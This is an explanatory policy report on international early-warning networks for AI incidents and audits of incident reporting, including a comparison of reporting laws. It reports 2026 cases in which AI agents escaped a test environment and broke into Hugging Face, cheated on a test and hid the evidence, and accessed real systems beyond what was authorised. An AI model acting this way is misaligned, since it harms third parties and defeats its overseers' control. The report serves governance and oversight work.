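# Global early-warning networks for AI incidents, and the audits that would verify them

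## What is an AI incident early-warning network, and why would it need audits?

An AI incident early-warning network is a standing arrangement by which governments, AI developers and other bodies detect harmful events involving AI systems, classify them, and warn each other across borders in time to limit the harm. No complete network exists. As of late 2026, there are public databases of incidents, some laws that require companies to report to a government, an agreement between the United States and China to open a channel for incident messages, and many proposals for something larger. A network would need audits because it depends on reports from companies and governments that may prefer not to disclose incidents. A compliance audit independently checks whether those required to report incidents did so completely, accurately and on time.

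Countries have reason to work together on AI incidents because AI systems already operate across borders. A company in one country may train a model that runs on servers in another and causes harm in a third. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports this description of the problem from a closed session in London in December 2025, where 36 experts from 12 countries discussed what governments and companies would need. The report collects views that had support among the participants, though they did not agree on all of them.

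### Incidents, hazards and disasters

Most of the vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its definitions are proposals without legal force, and the laws that require companies to report incidents use their own definitions. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts events by whether harm has happened yet.

An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who paid 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used deepfake videos to pose as Brad Pitt. This counts as an incident even if the software did not malfunction,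 because the definition includes deliberate misuse.

An *AI hazard* is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a hospital might find in a trial run that its new dosing software confuses micrograms with milligrams. A *near miss* is a failure that would have caused harm but for luck or a late intervention. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The hospital would have a near miss if the software had gone live and a nurse noticed a thousandfold overdose just before injecting it.

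A *serious AI incident* involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The Future Society's list of recent cases includes suicides of teenagers after harmful exchanges with companion chatbots, which would qualify where the chatbot contributed to the death. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. There is no real case to cite, but an AI-run attack would qualify if it shut off a region's power and water for two weeks in winter and left its people dependent on neighbouring regions for fuel and shelter.

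Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to interpret the word "serious", which is a problem for a warning network. For example, a man from Atlanta spent ten days in jail after a faulty facial-recognition match tied him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. One government might call that a serious violation of rights and another a regrettable error. If governments share only serious incidents across borders, the second government would not alert other countries. The definitions do help by covering a series of events as well as a single one, so small incidents can add up to a serious one.

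### From detection to learning

The developer or a victim is often the first to notice an AI incident, and they see different parts of it. The developer's logs may show a user getting the model to help with a weapon, or an intruder copying the model's parameters, while the injury happens later and somewhere else. The victim sees the injury but may not know that an AI system played a part. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through a set of escalation criteria and identified a class of cases in which the developer sees the triggering event but not the resulting harm. Companies that build products on a model see effects that its developer doesn't, and The Future Society notes that confidentiality clauses typically prevent each from seeing the other's data. Participants in the London session said that incidents surface mainly through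 journalism, social media and lawsuits.

A contact point, an office in each state or company that can be reached at any hour, classifies the incident. Under the scheme proposed by Gomez and colleagues, it can escalate the incident if it needs international coordination, alert other countries if they should know or could help, or discard the incident if no international response is necessary. They classified five of their ten cases as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. An AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can advise on whether the model is able to do what the report alleges, but it usually cannot force anyone to answer its questions. The London participants saw few working links between the institutes, which have the expertise, and the regulators, which have the legal powers. Classification can also fail for lack of data. Gomez and colleagues stress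 that triggers depend on definitions and definitions on data, so a threshold set at a number of injured people is useless if nobody can count them.

Notification is the formal message that an incident has occurred. Between two states, one contact point sends it to the other. In a larger network, a common body, such as a secretariat that all members recognise, would receive it once and pass it to every member at risk. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) contains something close to a standard form, with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, and a severity scale of hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The form suits record-keeping better than alarms, because the date and country of the incident are optional and Perset and colleagues state that they give no guidance on what to do after an incident.

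Response means stopping the harm. The developer can suspend accounts, block a technique or withdraw the model, a hospital can disconnect a system, and a regulator can warn everyone who runs the same software. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has no account to suspend, so most of the response falls to the people who might be affected next. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute, treats reporting and response as separate activities. Reporting usually runs one way, from industry to an authority, within a set period after the event, while response happens in real time and runs in several directions. According to the slides, a common pitfall is to believe that a duty to report can replace an ability to respond. That ability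 is currently weak if the London participants are right that many organisations have never tested their response plans.

Learning from an incident takes longest. Investigators work out the cause, the AI security institute adds the failure to its tests, and the common body compares the case with reports from elsewhere. That comparison is hard to make without a common body, because if ten countries each have one small fraud, each police force sees a minor case, even if the same tool was used in all ten.

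### What makes a warning early

A message that arrives after the harm has spread is only a record. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the same team's work on escalation, puts the requirement in words: escalation must come soon enough for containment, mitigation and a shared response. As a condition on time, it looks like this:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{notify}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{next}}$$

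The clock starts when the first victim suffers harm, and $T_{\text{next}}$ is the time the harm needs to reach the next one.

In an invented case, an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, locks the patient records of a hospital in Lyon through a flaw in its scheduling software. The criminals who run the agent have set it to look for other hospitals with the same software, and it would need 30 hours from the first attack to find and enter one in Montreal. Staff in Lyon take 9 hours to see that this is no ordinary outage and call the French contact point. The contact point, the AI security institute and the developer take another 5 hours to establish that an AI agent was responsible and that the flaw exists elsewhere. Their warning takes 2 hours to reach the right office in Canada, and Canadian hospitals take 8 hours to close the flaw. They finish 24 hours after the attack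 in Lyon, six hours before the agent would have entered the Montreal hospital.

An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, proposes that national AI safety institutes commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. If the notification in the hospital case took 24 hours and nothing else changed, the total would be 46 hours, and Montreal would lose its records. If it took 48 hours, the total would be 70, and a third hospital, which the agent reaches at hour 60, would lose its records too. If the agent instead moved from each hospital to two more, two hospitals after Lyon would lose their records with a 46-hour total, and six with a 70-hour total. The proposed commitment would still be quick enough for a fraud that spreads over weeks, so no single deadline fits every kind of harm.

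Instant communication between Paris and Ottawa would save at most two of the 24 hours, while detection and action take up 17. Members can decide faster if they have agreed beforehand that certain events, such as the theft of a model's parameters, call for an alert without proof of harm. The largest gain comes from catching the hazard before it causes harm. If the developer had noticed the agent probing hospital software the day before the attack, the warning could have reached Lyon as well.

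### A database, a duty, a hotline and a network

People use "incident reporting" for arrangements that serve quite different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems along seven dimensions, three of which are enough to distinguish these arrangements: who submits and who receives reports, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what happens after a report is made.

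| Arrangement | Who submits | Who receives | Enforced? | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public database | Journalists, in effect | Anyone who looks | No | Research and policy |
| Legal duty to report | The company | A public authority | Yes | Oversight, perhaps a penalty |
| Hotline between states | One government | Another government | Only by agreement | Talks between officials |
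| Early-warning network | Companies, victims, governments | Every member at risk | Depends on the design | Containment in several countries |

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a database, though its stated goal of tracking events in real time could make it sound like an alarm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The process runs daily on events from one to four days earlier, which gives the press time to cover them. This delay improves the record, but in the hospital case it would use up at least 24 of the 30 hours before anyone had decided anything. The OECD also thinks the monitor probably holds only a subset of all incidents, which is to be expected because it relies on news coverage.

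Legal reporting duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, can reveal events that no newspaper covers. But a duty to report to one's own government does not by itself ensure that the report reaches another country.

A hotline covers only that last stretch, and without incident reports from AI companies at home, the officials using it would have little to pass on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The Chinese one has "AI incidents" and the American one "SI incidents", for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI in general. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something to be established at the coming talks in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.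 Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents, and that both must then agree on a threshold for telling the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country, as happened in 2026 when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

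A network joins these parts. It collects what companies must report and what victims and journalists notice, applies common criteria, and sends the result to everyone who can still act on it. Technical staff who already know each other would do the daily work, and political leaders would have a line to one another for the rare cases that the staff cannot handle. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, sees a use for both standing technical networks and what it calls emergency back-channels between decision-makers.

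### Why silence calls for an audit

Suppose that a contact point receives no reports from a large developer for three months. Either nothing happened, or something happened and nobody reported it. How much the silence is worth depends on how reliably that developer reports. Let $p$ be the chance that it had a reportable incident in those months, and $r$ the chance that it would have reported one. After a quiet quarter, the chance that there was an incident all the same is

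$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 20 percent, a figure invented for illustration, and a developer reports nine incidents in ten, three months without a report leave about a 2 percent chance that an incident occurred. If the developer reports three in ten, the chance is about 15 percent, and the network has learned very little from the lack of reports. Nobody can work out $r$ from the reports received. An audit can estimate it by searching the developer's own records for events that met the definition and comparing them with what the developer sent.

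$r$ is probably well below one, because disclosure brings legal liability, bad publicity and regulators' attention. The London participants expected purely voluntary schemes to miss serious harms systematically. They were nearly as critical of purely mandatory schemes, which may produce thin reports that companies file only to comply. An audit therefore has to check the quality of reports as well as their number.

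An audit of reporting checks whether the developer sent its incident report on time, whether the report was accurate, and whether the logs contain other break-ins that the developer kept to itself. It is easy to confuse with a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Before release, evaluators might have asked whether the model behind the Lyon attack could break into a hospital network unaided. An accident investigation looks for the causes of a known event, such as how the agent got in and why the developer's monitoring missed it. Because the audit covers only reporting, a company could pass it with a model that keeps failing, or fail it with a model that passed every evaluation.

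One reason to keep auditors and investigators in separate offices is that engineers will probably say less to an investigator who also grades their employer's compliance. Aviation investigators examine near misses under a no-blame principle, as Gomez and colleagues point out, so that people will talk. An auditor cannot promise to avoid blame, because an audit has to establish whether someone broke a rule.

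An audit also needs records. According to The Future Society, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) use new models internally before releasing them publicly, and no outside rule requires them to document that use. Dangerous behaviour often first appears during this internal use. If a developer kept no log of it, an auditor can establish that the log is missing but not what happened.

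## How did word of the 2026 incidents travel?

Word of the main AI incidents of 2026 travelled slowly, mostly because nobody had noticed them. Developers kept logs of their internal tests, but they searched many of these logs only weeks or months later, after one incident had reached the news. Once a developer knew of a break-in, it sometimes told the victim within days, but in one case it waited about a month. In an earlier case, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images from December 2025. Here everyone could see the harm, but no government could stop it outside its own borders.

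### Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on several OpenAI models got out of a test environment where OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's internal messaging platform.

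Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, dated the discovery only to "earlier this week". The company had told law enforcement and could see that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know whose model the agents used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

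OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems led to an investigation. A day later, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

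A network could have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's post and this match. Hugging Face held traces of an OpenAI server, while OpenAI held the agents' logs. If a common body had sent the traces to all frontier developers on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server that day. The delay mattered because the agents began attacking OpenAI's internal network on 13 July and had full administrator access to a research cluster by the 19th. A network might also have helped Hugging Face with its analysis. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack logs because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines.

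No network would have prevented the break-in, since the agents had finished at Hugging Face before any outside body could have circulated a warning. The earliest signs appeared inside OpenAI in late May, about six weeks before the attack, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what this meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the agents' behaviour, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7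 to 13 July, which excluded the signs missed in May.

In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the attack, and that it was notifying the owners directly. It did not say when it notified each owner.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

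OpenAI found the case only because it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the access by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least 29 days after learning of it.

Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages cover what came next. A minister released them to parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order. Officials wrote these messages as events unfolded, so they are better evidence than a company's later account.

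OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened it about 35 hours later during a daily check. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency that evening and took the portal offline. On 19 September an adviser in the responsible minister's office asked whether anyone had contacted the Australian AI Safety Institute, and suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Nobody had, and the institute and the prime minister's office both heard that day, nine days after the email.

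The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. His own officials had also been slow to tell the public, and one of them planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the Australian government's consent.

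A network could have saved more time here than in any of the other cases. Night staff at a contact point would have read the message about 35 hours sooner and known whom to call. The longer delay, from 12 August to 10 September, is harder to remove because OpenAI could have emailed the Australian government on any of those days. A better channel would have helped only if it came with a deadline. The portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented the flaw, and anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it. A network could not have passed on a warning until OpenAI found the access, which it did by 12 August.

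Officials rated the impact as low, and calling the AI Safety Institute earlier might have changed little in this case. If the fault had spread to other agencies, the nine-day delay could have done serious harm.

### Anthropic, Google and a shared testing firm

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July also led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own tests. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 test runs and halted all its cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April. In the most serious, Claude obtained credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, malicious software that Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further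 into a security company. The third was a break-in to a company's web application.

Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing.

All three incidents happened in tests that involved Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for several developers. The tests should have had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July as well. Irregular said that it notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google was among them, because its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May.

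These dates suggest that OpenAI's public statement led to a series of discoveries within about ten days, from Anthropic's search to Irregular's notices. However, Irregular may have found the other cases independently. Accounts also differ on how Google learned of its incidents. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's statement that it detected them in July, while Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of that month.

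Google did not disclose the break-ins publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal article. Qazinform reports that Google saw no need to tell the public because the model's safety mechanisms had stopped the model. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google informed the three companies and that a spokesperson said it had notified authorities. It is not publicly known which authorities Google notified, or when it told them or the companies.

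Faster notification would have made almost no difference to the victims in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic took about three months to look and then only three days to write to them. In the Gemini case, a network could have shortened the seven or eight weeks when Google knew but the public, and perhaps some governments, did not. It could have done more if someone had read the transcripts in April. Irregular could then have closed the connection before Gemini's test in May, and the three companies affected in that case might have been spared.

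An outside party, the public registry where Claude had placed its malicious software, held one piece of the evidence. The registry automatically removed the software after about an hour, which protected later users but did not lead anyone to the AI test that had produced it.

### Grok

In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including minors, without their consent. Users could upload a photograph and tell Grok to undress the person in it. Governments learned of this almost at once and responded within days.

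Each authority acted within its own territory. According to Just Security, Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network on which Grok runs. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked the images only where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could still make them.

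The article, which calls for a rapid-response network among national AI safety institutes, blames the lack of channels between governments. Its chronology only partly supports that explanation. Regulators in many countries learned of the harm in time without a network, so quicker warnings would have made little difference. They lacked a way to make xAI change the product everywhere. A network could have helped them agree on one joint demand, but xAI would have been free to refuse it in any country whose law allowed the images. The article recognises part of this difficulty. Alongside the network, it proposes separate notification agreements between governments, which could include a minimum duty to respond as well as a duty to inform.

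### Detecting and telling

The table separates the time it took to detect each incident from the time it took to tell others, to show how much time a faster channel could have saved. It counts the delay in telling others from the day the developer knew its own system was involved.

| Case | Delay in detecting | Delay in telling those affected | Delay in telling the public | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
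| Hugging Face | Victim: up to 5 days. OpenAI: 9 days | Same day | 1 day | The day Hugging Face noticed; when the owners of the other services heard |
| Medicare | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | The day OpenAI found the access |
| Anthropic | 85 to 114 days for the earliest incident | 3 days | 6 days | Exact dates of the break-ins; when the third organisation received word |
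| Gemini | 7 to 13 weeks | Unknown | 7 to 8 weeks | When Google told the companies and the authorities |
| Grok | Almost none | None, as the harm was visible | None, as the harm was visible | When xAI first knew; when its restrictions took effect |

An instant and perfectly reliable channel would have saved at most three of the roughly 90 to 115 days in Anthropic's earliest case. In the Medicare case, it could have saved at least 29 of the 84 days if OpenAI had used it immediately. Victims' reports would not have solved the problem, because Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of the break-ins from the developers. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, caught the intruder itself.

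The table probably understates the typical delay, because it contains only incidents that somebody found and made public. A break-in recorded in a transcript that nobody has read yet has a longer delay than any of these. Most of the dates also come from the companies responsible. Of those dates, the ones for the Hugging Face incident are the best supported, because the victim published its own dates before it knew who the attacker was.

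### Misaligned agents or badly run tests

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN General Assembly established, published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the panel's main argument is that misalignment is a harder problem than ordinary errors. An ordinary AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent can reduce such errors. The panel uses "misalignment" to mean that a capable system's actions consistently work towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, and making such a system more competent can make the misalignment worse.

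The panel concluded that the OpenAI agents were a documented example of misalignment, because they set out to cheat on a test and went to great lengths to hide the evidence. It also found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response had all failed at once.

The incidents can also be read as ordinary engineering failures. Anthropic calls its own "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. Claude had been told in its instructions that the test had no internet access, so it treated the real companies it reached as part of the exercise. Google also denies that Gemini was misaligned, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes that incident to human error.

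Both readings can be right because they mostly concern different events. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Claude and Gemini used a connection that people had left open. Some of the OpenAI agents wrote in their recorded reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway. OpenAI itself counts misalignment among the causes, which is significant because a company has reason to prefer the less alarming explanation.

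Each side also has awkward evidence to explain. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT, so the test setup mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the model recognised in all four runs that the target was real but never stopped for that reason, which a misconfigured connection does not explain.

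The cause of an incident determines who needs a warning. If the cause is an open connection at a testing firm, the firm's other customers need to know, and they can check their own tests within a day. If the cause is a tendency that a model acquired in training, everyone who runs that model and every developer who trains models in a similar way needs to know, and they may have no quick fix.

The cause of an event should matter less in deciding whether to report it. Google treated the absence of misalignment as a reason not to tell the public, but the OECD's definition of an incident depends on harm. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google's claim that the three companies suffered no harm. If that is true, the Gemini break-ins were hazards rather than incidents. Google has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they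 were harmed.

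## Who must already report AI incidents, and what do the laws miss?

Developers disclosed most of the 2026 incidents voluntarily, or after a victim or journalist had made them public. Laws in the European Union, California and China already require companies to report some AI incidents to an authority, and New York's law will from 1 January 2027. Most of these laws require a report only after serious harm has happened, and none requires the authority to warn countries outside its territory or bloc. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement, though the White House is considering one.

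| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Duty to warn other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority | Administrative fines | Inside the EU only: national authorities notify the European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that carries systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
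| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public safety authority | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | None; the state may inform the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | None |
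| China, rules on generative AI and synthetic media | Illegal content or misuse | Prompt, with no number of days | Internet regulator and other authorities | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service | None |

### Europe's two duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive fields such as hiring, medical devices and critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, or 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or infringed rights on a wide scale.

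It is unclear how much Article 73 currently covers. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so the postponement may not cover it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts Article 73 as binding and in force, but its data closed on 30 July, three days before the article was due to apply. Article 73 has probably been legally in effect since August 2026, but providers will probably have little to report under it until December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the main rules for those systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus also requires certain providers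 to report directly to the EU's AI Office rather than to a national authority, with the same deadlines.

The postponement does not affect Article 55, which matters more for frontier developers. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include every model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The article sets no deadlines in days. Those are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes as voluntary guidance for showing compliance with the Act. A developer that has signed the Code must send a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters; 10 days for a death; and 15 days for serious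 harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch the press and incident databases for incidents involving their models, and give users and outsiders a way to report problems. Signatories have to keep the documents for at least five years, which would help an auditor check these details. A developer that has not signed the Code still has to report, but it would be hard to prove that it reported late.

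### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage;
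- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In California, only the deception category applies without actual harm. A developer would have to report the theft of its model's parameters there only if somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed, whereas the EU Code would require a report within five days. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, says that Californian officials judged the Hugging Face attack to be below the state's threshold, but that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about it.

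New York's RAISE Act defines incidents much as California's law does, but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts New York's 72 hours with the deadlines in California and the EU Code, which depend on severity. California's law has one advantage for a warning network: members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which gives the state a second source when a developer doesn't report.

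China's AI rules mainly concern content. The Future of Life Institute summarises two sets of rules from 2023. Under one, providers of generative AI must promptly remove unlawful content, correct the model where necessary, and report the matter, including misuse by users, to the authorities. Under the other, providers of synthetic media must also keep records and report in a "timely" way to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A deepfake fraud would fall under these rules, but an agent that breaks into a company's servers without producing illegal content might not. China's general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, fill part of this gap. They require the operator of the affected network to report serious incidents within hours, but the operator may not know that an AI system was involved.

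The Chinese government has broad power over technology companies, but it has no single office for AI safety. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, policy researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write that several ministries share supervision and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a 24-hour protocol and contacts at government agencies for specific risks. If the company's account is accurate, that is close to what a network needs.

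### The United States has demands but no federal duty

Lee and Hedlin point out in Delo that no federal law or regulation requires American AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. In *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF backed a bill to standardise how the country tracks AI incidents and flaws. Lee and Hedlin describe the federal bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models as stalled.

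Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could leave the country with fewer duties than it has now. According to RadarFirst's *FRONTIER Act AI Incident Management*, a software vendor's blog post, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and reporting of serious incidents. It would also override state laws on these matters. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws affected. It objects that nothing in the bill ties the override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the states would still be unable to enforce their own.

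The executive branch acted in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force President Trump had created on 4 October, then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting incidents.

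Neither the Super Intelligence Force nor the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September creates a legal duty to report incidents. The Force is not a regulator, and Lee and Hedlin note in Delo that the accord sets no reporting deadlines and does not require companies to notify a regulator. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but nobody has attached a penalty to it.

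Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter proposes to examine whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, cited the visa applications on 17 October as a reason for considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. A general duty backed by fines would probably require an act of Congress.

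The most useful federal text so far is a voluntary set of ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents, which NIST and two security agencies published on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the document's definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Neither definition requires harm, so they suit the break-ins of 2026 better than SB 53 does. However, they exclude agents that an attacker has directed or tricked. The invented Lyon hospital attack above would not count because criminals directed the agent.

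NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA ask companies to report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies are not legally required to follow these practices.

### Two surveys of the rest of the world

Schwab and colleagues looked for reporting duties in places that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Their working draft covers 19 countries and territories plus the EU itself, and leaves out the United States, China and all military and national security rules. Four of the five authors belong to a research programme at Arcadia Impact and the fifth to The Future Society, which co-leads a campaign for international limits on AI, so the team has some interest in finding gaps.

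Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the team searched laws, guidelines, strategies and bills using the same list of terms, translated into each local language. They worked from the original texts rather than summaries, used AI models to help extract the provisions, and asked outside experts to check the results. They recorded a provision as absent only when they had completed the search and found nothing. A recorded absence is therefore more informative than an empty cell in an ordinary policy database, which may only mean that nobody looked.

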